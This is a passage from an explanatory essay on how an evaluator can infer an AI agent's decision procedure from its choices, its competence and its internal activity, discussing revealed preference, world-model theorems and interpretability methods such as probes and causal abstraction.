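For two machines with ten states each, the limit is 19 inputs. With seven possible menus at each step, there are about 10¹⁶ sequences of that length, which is too many to try. If the evaluator has the code for both machines, the sorting method finds a short sequence that separates them. Without the code, if a machine misbehaves only after one particular sequence of menus, finding that sequence can take an enormous number of attempts.

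Some machines with different states make the same choices on every sequence of requests. Suppose a program switches between two states after every request but uses the same city scores in both. It always agrees with the one-state scoring program, because merging its two states changes no output. Experiments can at most determine the simplest machine that behaves like the system, not whether the system has extra states.

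### Consistent purchases without hard calculations

Time limits are another possible way to learn about a procedure. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) note in *The complexity of the consumer problem* that finding the best basket a budget allows is NP-hard when goods come in whole units. No known method solves every case in a reasonable amount of time as the number of goods grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If a shop sells 100 different items and we can buy at most one of each, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible baskets. However, satisfying GARP in such a shop doesn't necessarily mean that a program is solving very hard problems.

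Echenique, Golovin and Wierman proved in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010) that if a set of purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function, it is also consistent with maximising one that is easy to maximise. Easy means solvable in strongly polynomial time: the number of arithmetic steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem and doesn't depend on how large the prices are. As *Complexity and economics* (2011) explains, earlier results about the difficulty of maximising utility assume that the buyer has a particular utility function, whereas economic theory requires only that some utility function fits the buyer's behaviour.

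The purchases that passed GARP earlier show how this can work. With $10 to spend on coffee and tea each time, the program bought (2, 6) at prices (2, 1) and (6, 2) at prices (1, 2). A much simpler shopper could keep a list of these two bundles and follow one rule:

```
if (6, 2) is affordable, buy it
otherwise, if (2, 6) is affordable, buy it
otherwise, buy nothing
```

At the first prices, the shopper can't afford (6, 2), so it buys (2, 6). At the second prices, it buys (6, 2). It reproduces both purchases without considering any other bundles.

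The same method works for any record that satisfies GARP. We rank the recorded bundles so that the ranking agrees with every revealed preference, and the shopper buys the highest-ranked one it can afford. Any other recorded bundle that was affordable at the time of a purchase ranks no higher than the bundle actually bought, so the original purchase is always a best choice. With 25 purchases, the shopper compares at most 25 bundles, however many goods the shop sells. (This shopper sees no benefit in anything beyond the recorded bundles, so it breaks the earlier assumption that a buyer can always improve slightly. It illustrates the theorem but doesn't prove it.)

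A new budget can distinguish the shopper from a program that maximises the utility function from Afriat's theorem. If both drinks cost $1, the shopper spends $8 on (6, 2) and keeps $2, while the program would buy (5, 5). But once the evaluator adds (5, 5) to the record, another easy procedure fits all three purchases. Some easy procedure will always fit the record as long as it is finite and consistent.

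The result changes for a rule that covers menus of every size. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, studies an investor who chooses among many risky assets at once. Camara assumes that the investor's choices maximise expected utility, that a computer could make them in polynomial time, and that income from one asset is interchangeable with income from another. If standard conjectures about hard problems are true, the investor's utility must then be a sum of separate utilities, one for each asset. The investor therefore behaves as if considering each asset on its own, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. An investor who cares only about total income must also be neutral towards risk. When income from different assets isn't interchangeable, Camara finds a looser restriction that allows some choices to depend on one another.

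Camara also shows that, for many goals, a fast procedure that satisfies the expected utility axioms can't guarantee any fixed share of the best possible result, however small. Other fast procedures violate the axioms but can guarantee a meaningful share, such as half. An evaluator who finds violations in a program that handles large problems should therefore check how good its results are before treating the violations as a fault, since they may come from a sensible shortcut.

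Larger problems can also distinguish procedures that make the same choices on small ones. *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods* (Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues) models buyers who have the same preferences but buy different things when the budget problem is hard, because they put different amounts of effort into solving it. An evaluator could apply this by giving two programs tighter budgets and more goods until their purchases differ, and recording how long each one takes.

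### Does the procedure matter?

Some economists think a model should be judged only by what it predicts about choices. Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, call the informal interpretation of a model's mathematics its story. The story of subjective expected utility is that people form probabilities and choose the action with the best average result. Gul and Pesendorfer argued that an implausible story cannot refute a model, and Dekel and Lipman agree. If a shopper uses a checklist, the score of 4, 2 and 1 still predicts every purchase, although the shopper never adds up points.

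Dekel and Lipman nevertheless think that the story matters, partly because it affects how far we should trust a model in new situations. If someone insures a house, we could explain the choice by a liking for buying insurance or by a dislike of risk. Both explanations fit the purchase, but the second also predicts how the person will invest. Dekel and Lipman would sometimes prefer a model with a believable story to one that fits the existing data slightly better.

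They also think a story helps people use a model. They imagine a black box that takes any menu and correctly predicts what a person will choose from it. An economist who wanted to design the best auction for that person would have to try every possible set of rules, because the box doesn't show which features of an auction matter. This seems right for a human economist, but a computer that could query the box billions of times might manage quite well without a story.

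The argument about new situations is more important for an evaluator. To predict whether a new page layout will change its sales, a retailer needs to know whether its customers satisfice, and it can't learn that from a ranking fitted to their choices under the old layout. So even someone who cares only about predictions has a reason to study the procedure, as long as some realistic change would make its choices differ from those of the alternative procedures. This reason doesn't apply to the program with two redundant states, because its outputs always match the simpler program's.

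Block would say that the procedure matters even when it makes no difference to any prediction. He defended psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Many philosophers take a similar view of agency and hold that a system has beliefs and goals only if it has the right inner organisation. We already judge intelligence this way. If we found out that a robot playing brilliant chess was repeating moves sent by radio from a grandmaster, we would credit the grandmaster. Block thought we should likewise credit the programmers of his conversation machine, who had supplied all its replies in advance.

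The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view much closer to the economists'. He held that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, then it really has them. Someone who shares this view can reply to Block that his machine would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe, so our intuitions about it may be a poor guide to real systems. That is a good reason not to worry that an actual chatbot is a complete lookup table, but it is a weaker reply to Block's claim about what intelligence is, because a definition can be wrong about cases that never occur.

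Even if Block is right, his example rules out only one kind of inner organisation. It leaves open whether an agent has to compare scores or could work through a checklist instead.

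## What competence and internal measurements show about the procedure

Nobody could build a lookup table as large as Block's, so real systems that succeed at many hard tasks may need certain internal parts, such as a model of their surroundings. If so, an evaluator can learn about a system's procedure from how well it performs, which consistency tests don't measure. An evaluator with access to the system's internal activity can also measure it, change it, and see whether the system's choices change.

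### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

In 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He did not think the question was well specified yet. "Agent-like architecture" could mean that a system has a goal and a model of the world, and searches for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

Garrabrant did not regard a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because somebody has to fill it in, and that may require an agent. In his longer version of the conjecture, the architecture must exist somewhere in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. For Block's machine, the architecture is in the programmers who wrote the conversations. If a program printed every possible table, we would need something like an agent to pick out a good one.

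These additions make the conjecture harder to refute but less useful to an evaluator. A company that runs a booking program wants to know whether the program itself plans. It learns little from hearing that something in the program's history planned. If evolution counts as a search, even an insect that repeats a fixed routine fits the conjecture.

John Wentworth gave his own version in 2022. In a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a reader suggested a nuclear bomb and a virus as possible counterexamples. A bomb reliably changes distant objects, and a virus can make a whole population cough, but neither of them plans. The reader conceded that these cases don't really refute the conjecture. The disorder a bomb creates is hardly a specific target, and someone could argue that only a planner could have built the virus.

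Alex Altair set out a more detailed version in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). In his working definition, an agent has a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict what candidate actions would lead to, and a representation of its values that selects the best outcome. He proposes the following steps:

1. Run every program in some large class in many different environments.
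2. Keep the programs that perform well.
3. Discard programs with very long descriptions. This removes lookup tables, which need a row for every possible series of observations.
4. Work out how much agent structure the remaining programs must have.

Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the minimum amount of structure a program must have, given its running time, performance and length. The minimum should rise as programs run longer, perform closer to the ideal and face a stricter length limit. That limit can't be so strict that it also excludes real agents.

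The environments also need to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a program that always followed the left-hand wall would solve every one without planning. Altair says his version is not yet even a conjecture, because he has not defined terms such as "degree of agent structure", and he allows that some programs might perform perfectly with no agent structure. *Agent structure problem*, a summary of the question by the research group Dovetail, argues that the existence of such programs would be good for safety, because they would be reliable without being agents.

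### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Researchers have made more progress on one item in Altair's list, the world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people have used the term for video generators, learned simulators and several other things. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it to mean an approximation of the probability that each action will lead from one state of the environment to another. They prove that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of long tasks must have learned such an approximation.

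Their environments have finitely many states, at least two actions, and probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees the current state, and never chooses at random. The evaluator gives it goals, each a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer". For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. If δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

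Suppose a booking program can check whether a seat has become free on a full flight, and each check finds one with probability p. The evaluator wants to know what the program has learned about p, and sets it this goal:

- Press the left button, then find a seat on at most k of the next ten checks; or
- press the right button, then find a seat on more than k of them.

The program commits itself with its first press, so it should press the button for whichever result is more likely. If p is 0.3, the probabilities are:

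| k | At most k seats | More than k seats | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best press changes from right to left at k = 3, so the evaluator estimates p as 3/10. If a program always makes the best choice, a change at k = 3 means p is between about 0.26 and 0.36. Goals with more checks give a narrower range.

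A program with a small δ may sometimes press the wrong button, but only when the two results are almost equally likely. For general δ, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The formula follows from the results of N checks, which find Np seats on average. If the program goes for a result that has probability w, the limit on failure requires w ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − w). By a standard inequality, the chance that the number of seats falls at least t below its average is at most σ²/(σ² + t²), where σ² = Np(1 − p), and likewise for at least t above. Together, these show that the switching point is within σ/√(1 − δ) of Np. Each check takes two sub-goals (make the check, then get the stated result) and the first press takes one, so n − 1 = 2N. Dividing the bound by N and substituting for N gives the formula.

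| Checks per goal | Depth of goal | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The errors are for p = 0.3. Even a program with only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals p quite accurately if it can reach that rate on long enough goals.

The result does not apply to agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. Suppose a program checks the airline's website instead of phoning because the website is more likely to find a seat on the next step. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 10% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at all such one-step goals even though its choices put no limits on what the individual probabilities could be.

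The method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee accurate results. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from choices, but those probabilities only have to fit the choices and may be badly wrong about the world. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities because they assume the agent succeeds in that environment. If we assume instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own world model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

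### Random choices and hidden information

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and can't always see the state of the environment. The extended result requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that chose a button by flipping a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing about p.

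He also shows that simpler goals are enough. For example, the evaluator could ask the program to bet either that the next check will find a seat or that the next s checks will all fail. These bets win with probabilities p and (1 − p)^s, respectively. With p = 0.3, the program bets on failure when s is 3, because 0.7³ is 0.34, and on success when s is 4, because 0.7⁴ is 0.24. If the program always takes the better bet, these two choices show that p is between 0.28 and 0.32.

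*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to do well only on average across a set of bets. Suppose an agent bets on whether an event with probability 0.8 will happen. If it takes the wrong side with probability w, it wins 0.8 − 0.6w of the time, which falls short of the best possible rate by a fraction 0.75w. An average shortfall of 3% on such bets therefore means that it takes the wrong side 4% of the time. A low shortfall shows that the agent can tell which outcomes are likely.

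Success on these bets does not show what probabilities the program assigns to the events. Nayebi constructs environments in which the events' probabilities differ but every such bet has the same best answer. Savage's method, which compares each event with bets at known odds, approximately recovers the program's probabilities, even if the program occasionally takes the worse bet.

Another of Nayebi's theorems shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a booking program receives the message "payment pending" and has to bet on whether the payment will go through. Card payments go through 90% of the time and vouchers 10%, but the message is the same for both. A program with no record of how the customer paid has to bet the same way in both cases. If it bets on success with probability q, it bets on the less likely outcome with probability 1 − q for cards and q for vouchers. Its average shortfall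 across the two is 44% for any value of q. So a program with a much smaller shortfall must be using some record of the payment method.

This result depends on the bets or, as Nayebi puts it, necessity is "task-relative". If vouchers went through 80% of the time, the best bet would be the same for both payment methods, and the program would not need to store how the customer paid.

When information is hidden, recovering the environment's probabilities usually takes extra assumptions. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that the evaluator can keep restarting the environment to recreate the same situation, which lets them recover a model that predicts what the agent will observe. Cifuentes doesn't assume restarts, but his goals refer to the true states, which the agent may be unable to see, so it could achieve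 a goal without knowing it.

### What a recovered world model leaves open

Here are two programs that would press the same buttons in the seat test:

```
PROGRAM 1: PROBABILITY
  stored: chance of a seat = 0.3
  calculate the chance of at most k seats in N checks
  if it is above one half, press left; otherwise, press right

PROGRAM 2: SWITCHING POINTS
  stored: 3 for 10 checks, 30 for 100 checks, 300 for 1,000 checks
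  look up the switching point for N checks
  if k is at least that number, press left; otherwise, press right
```

The evaluator recovers a probability of 0.3 from both, but only the first stores it in a separate component, while the second spreads the same information across a list of rules. A complete lookup table would also pass, because the theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works. The theorem therefore shows that a competent agent must contain certain information, which is a weaker claim than Altair wants. The agent need not have a module that holds the information or uses it to simulate the future.

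The results do not identify a search process either. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Cifuentes finds that, in his version of the theorem, an agent can do as well as possible by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random. There is no time limit, so it will eventually return to the right place as often as the goal requires. He suggests that the theorem might fail if agents also had to be fast.

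These results also don't identify a utility function, because the evaluator supplies every goal. A program that can pursue any goal we give it might pursue any of those goals, or none, when we stop giving it goals. For example, the two seat programs would reveal the same probability whether they preferred to send a customer to Amsterdam or Cardiff.

Even perfect knowledge of the probabilities leaves some causal questions unanswered. Suppose half of all customers reply to an email reminder, and half reply to a phone reminder. The same customers might reply to both, or each customer might reply to only one. Nayebi shows that the recovered probabilities are not enough to answer such questions about what the same customer would have done otherwise. This is one reason these probabilities may not predict behaviour in changed settings.

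An evaluator can learn some things from the theorems that consistency tests can't show. A program that always splits its budget equally satisfies GARP without containing any information about its surroundings. But a program that does well at the seat goals must contain information about how often seats become free, and one that does well at the payment bets must retain information about how customers paid. If a developer claimed that a very successful trading program contained no information about how prices move, results like these would give us grounds to doubt the claim, provided the program's tasks were similar enough to the theorems' goals.

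### When can we interpret a process as having goals and beliefs?

Dennett would say that predictable, successful behaviour is all there is to having goals and beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical framework inspired by his view. It assumes we know how a system would respond to any series of inputs. We then imagine an environment for the system and a rule for what counts as success. If the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment, we can interpret it as believing it is there and wanting that kind of success. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

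Every system has an interpretation of this kind, such as one in which success is certain whatever the system does, so all behaviour is equally good. We could make the test stricter by requiring that no other behaviour would do as well. This excludes systems that choose at random, because random behaviour is a mixture of fixed policies, and if the mixture is the best possible, each policy in it does equally well.

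However, the stricter test excludes nothing else. For any system that doesn't choose at random, we can imagine an environment in which it loses all chance of success the first time it departs from its actual behaviour. We would then interpret the twitching machine as believing that it will fail forever if it stops twitching. This is the same trick as Shah's utility function over histories, with beliefs added. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of "no-go theorem" for recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

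A system's behavior can also fit several very different interpretations, and its actions can be a misleading guide to its beliefs. Suppose a program submits a booking that goes through 90% of the time, but receives no confirmation. It can then press one of two buttons. The left button makes a booking only if the first attempt worked, and the right button only if it failed. A program that wants at least one booking should press right, because the left button makes a booking only when the program already has one. An observer who thought it was trying to make a booking with this press, whether or not it already had one, would conclude that it believed the first attempt had probably failed, even if it knew the 90% success rate.

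McGregor and colleagues prove that, without limits on memory or other resources, we can always describe the system's later behaviour by updating its beliefs as if it had learned that it has not succeeded yet, even if it has.

They acknowledge that their framework lacks one of Dennett's main ideas, that treating a system as an agent is much more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that limits on what a system can compute or remember would account for this difference. They also don't claim that a system thinks about the beliefs we attribute to it. We therefore can't use their framework to determine whether a program compares scores, follows rules or looks up answers without evidence from inside the program.

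### Reading a quantity from a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, whose activity on a given input is a list of numbers. Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to predict some quantity from these numbers. The readouts that predicted Mazeika and colleagues' fitted utilities are probes.

A probe can find a quantity that the system never uses. Suppose the earlier rules program has a memory cell for each city, which contains 1 if the city is on the menu and 0 if it isn't. We show the program one city at a time and train a probe to predict the scores of 1, 4 and 5. The probe can do this perfectly by multiplying the values in the three cells by 1, 4 and 5 and adding the results. But those numbers are in the probe, and the program contains no scores. Richens and colleagues point out that when a probe finds a world model, the model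 may be in the agent, in the probe, or in both jointly.

One control is to train a second probe on made-up scores, such as 7, −2 and 100. It would fit the rules program equally well, so the first probe's success was uninformative. With hundreds of cities, the evaluator could also leave some out of the training. If probes can predict those cities' utilities but not their made-up scores, the network's activity contains real information about the utilities, though the network may not use it to choose.

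### Changing it and watching the choice

We can test whether a choice depends on a quantity by changing the quantity and seeing what the system chooses. A common method is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the system's internal activity from one run into another. We can use it to distinguish the scoring program from the rules program, even though they agree on every menu of three cities.

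Suppose the original menu is Amsterdam and Bangkok, and the other menu is Cardiff and Bangkok.

| Program | What we copy from the other run | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | The score of the first city listed (5, replacing 1) | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| Rules | The answer to "Is Cardiff on the menu?" (yes, replacing no) | Bangkok | Cardiff |

The scoring program now picks Amsterdam because it has the higher score. The rules program returns Cardiff, which is not on the menu. Choice data could not give the evaluator this evidence, because no ordinary input could have produced either result.

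In a language model, the evaluator could look for a pattern of activity that seems to encode a city's utility and increase it by a known amount. If the model chose by comparing scores with Bradley–Terry noise, we could predict the new win rates. Say that Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and we raise Bangkok's by 1. We also have to consider the possibility that our change only makes the model more likely to output the word "Bangkok". Asking which city to drop distinguishes these explanations:

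| Question | Picks Bangkok before | After, if we raised its utility | After, if we only promoted the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam or Bangkok: which should we book? | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| Bangkok or Cardiff: which should we book? | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Amsterdam or Bangkok: which should we drop? | 27% | 12% | 50% |

The evaluator should also make a random change of the same size, to check whether just any disturbance would cause this reaction, and confirm that choices between other cities stay the same. These predictions assume that one stable utility guides both questions. If they fail, the model may have no such utility, or the evaluator may have changed the wrong activity.

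A similar test could check for planning. Suppose a program books a trip with two flights, and a probe finds activity that seems to represent the final destination. If we change that activity to represent Cardiff instead of Bangkok, a program that plans ahead should choose a first flight that connects to Cardiff, before it chooses the second. Richens and colleagues cite work by Bush and colleagues (2025) that suggests some agents may learn to plan without being given an explicit world model. They also warn of a circular argument, because if we assume that an agent will adapt sensibly whenever we alter what it represents, we have already assumed that it has a causal model of the world.

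### When the translation does the work

The variables in a neural network aren't labeled, so before making an interchange intervention, the evaluator has to decide which of its activity corresponds to each variable of a proposed algorithm. Researchers usually do this with an alignment map, which translates the activity in a layer into new variables and back. They swap the value of one new variable between runs and compare the network's output with what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The share of swaps for which the outputs match is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two always have matching effects.

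*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) shows that this accuracy depends heavily on which maps we allow. Most studies use linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of the units' activity. If we allow any reversible map, any network can perfectly match any algorithm for the task under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different activity.

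The reason is similar to the reason the probe could find scores in the rules program. If the network's activity identifies the input, a complicated enough map can compute from it the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map converts the result back into whatever activity makes the network give the required output. The map has then done the computation that we hoped to find in the network.

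Sutter and colleagues checked this in experiments with untrained networks, whose connections still had their random starting values.

| Network | Task | Accuracy with flexible maps |
|---|---|---|
| Small random networks | Hierarchical equality (are two pairs alike in whether their members match?) | Over 80% |
| Random language models | Indirect object identification (completing "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a ticket to…") | Up to 100% |

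They also found a match on the sentence task for the smallest trained Pythia models, which could not do the task. An accuracy of 100% is therefore evidence that a network has learned the algorithm only if the map is too simple to carry out the algorithm on its own.

Using only linear maps avoids the problem, but a network may store some information in a way these maps miss. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They do find that language models needed simpler maps for a perfect match as training progressed, so an evaluator can apply maps of increasing complexity to both the trained network and an untrained copy and compare the results. If a linear map reached 95% on the trained network and 30% on the copy, that would be good evidence that training had produced something like the algorithm. If it reached 100% on both, the match would not be evidence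 of this.

### Several explanations of one network

Even with strict criteria, different explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried both main strategies in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms neural networks implement.

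The first strategy is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task by itself, and then interpret what its units do. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms on the XOR network and found perfect matches for both, each in several places.

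A simple example shows how two interpretations can fit. Suppose a travel program sends an alert when exactly one of a customer's two flights is late, and a single internal value records which ones are late:

| Late flights | Internal value | At least one late? | Both late? | Only the first late? | Only the second late? | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | No | No | No | No |
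| Second | 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| First | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

One explanation is that the program checks for "at least one" and "both", and sends an alert if the answers are yes and no, respectively. Another is that it checks for "only the first" and "only the second", and sends an alert if either answer is yes. We can read all four answers from the internal value. Copying the whole value from one run to another changes the alert exactly as both explanations predict, so it cannot distinguish them.

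Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations of the same behaviour that met the same standards and simplified the network in the same way. These explanations therefore compete, unlike, for example, explanations at different levels of detail, which scientists often accept together. Méloux and colleagues discuss three replies. We could accept more than one explanation as long as each makes good predictions or lets us control the network. We could adopt stricter criteria that fewer explanations meet. Or we could require several kinds of evidence for an explanation before accepting it.

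*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation, but in need of further theory to complement it. The paper also objects that, under causal abstraction, a network either matches an algorithm or doesn't, although explanations can be partly right.

We don't know how far the problem extends to larger networks. Nobody can check every explanation of a language model, and if the model does many tasks, fewer explanations might fit it, or far more. Accepting both explanations of the flight alert seems harmless because they agree about every alert, but accepting two explanations of a model's values or planning is riskier. "The model compares utilities" and "the model follows a checklist" might both fit every intervention so far, yet suggest different ways to correct the model and different failures afterward.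 The evaluator then needs an intervention for which the two explanations predict different choices.
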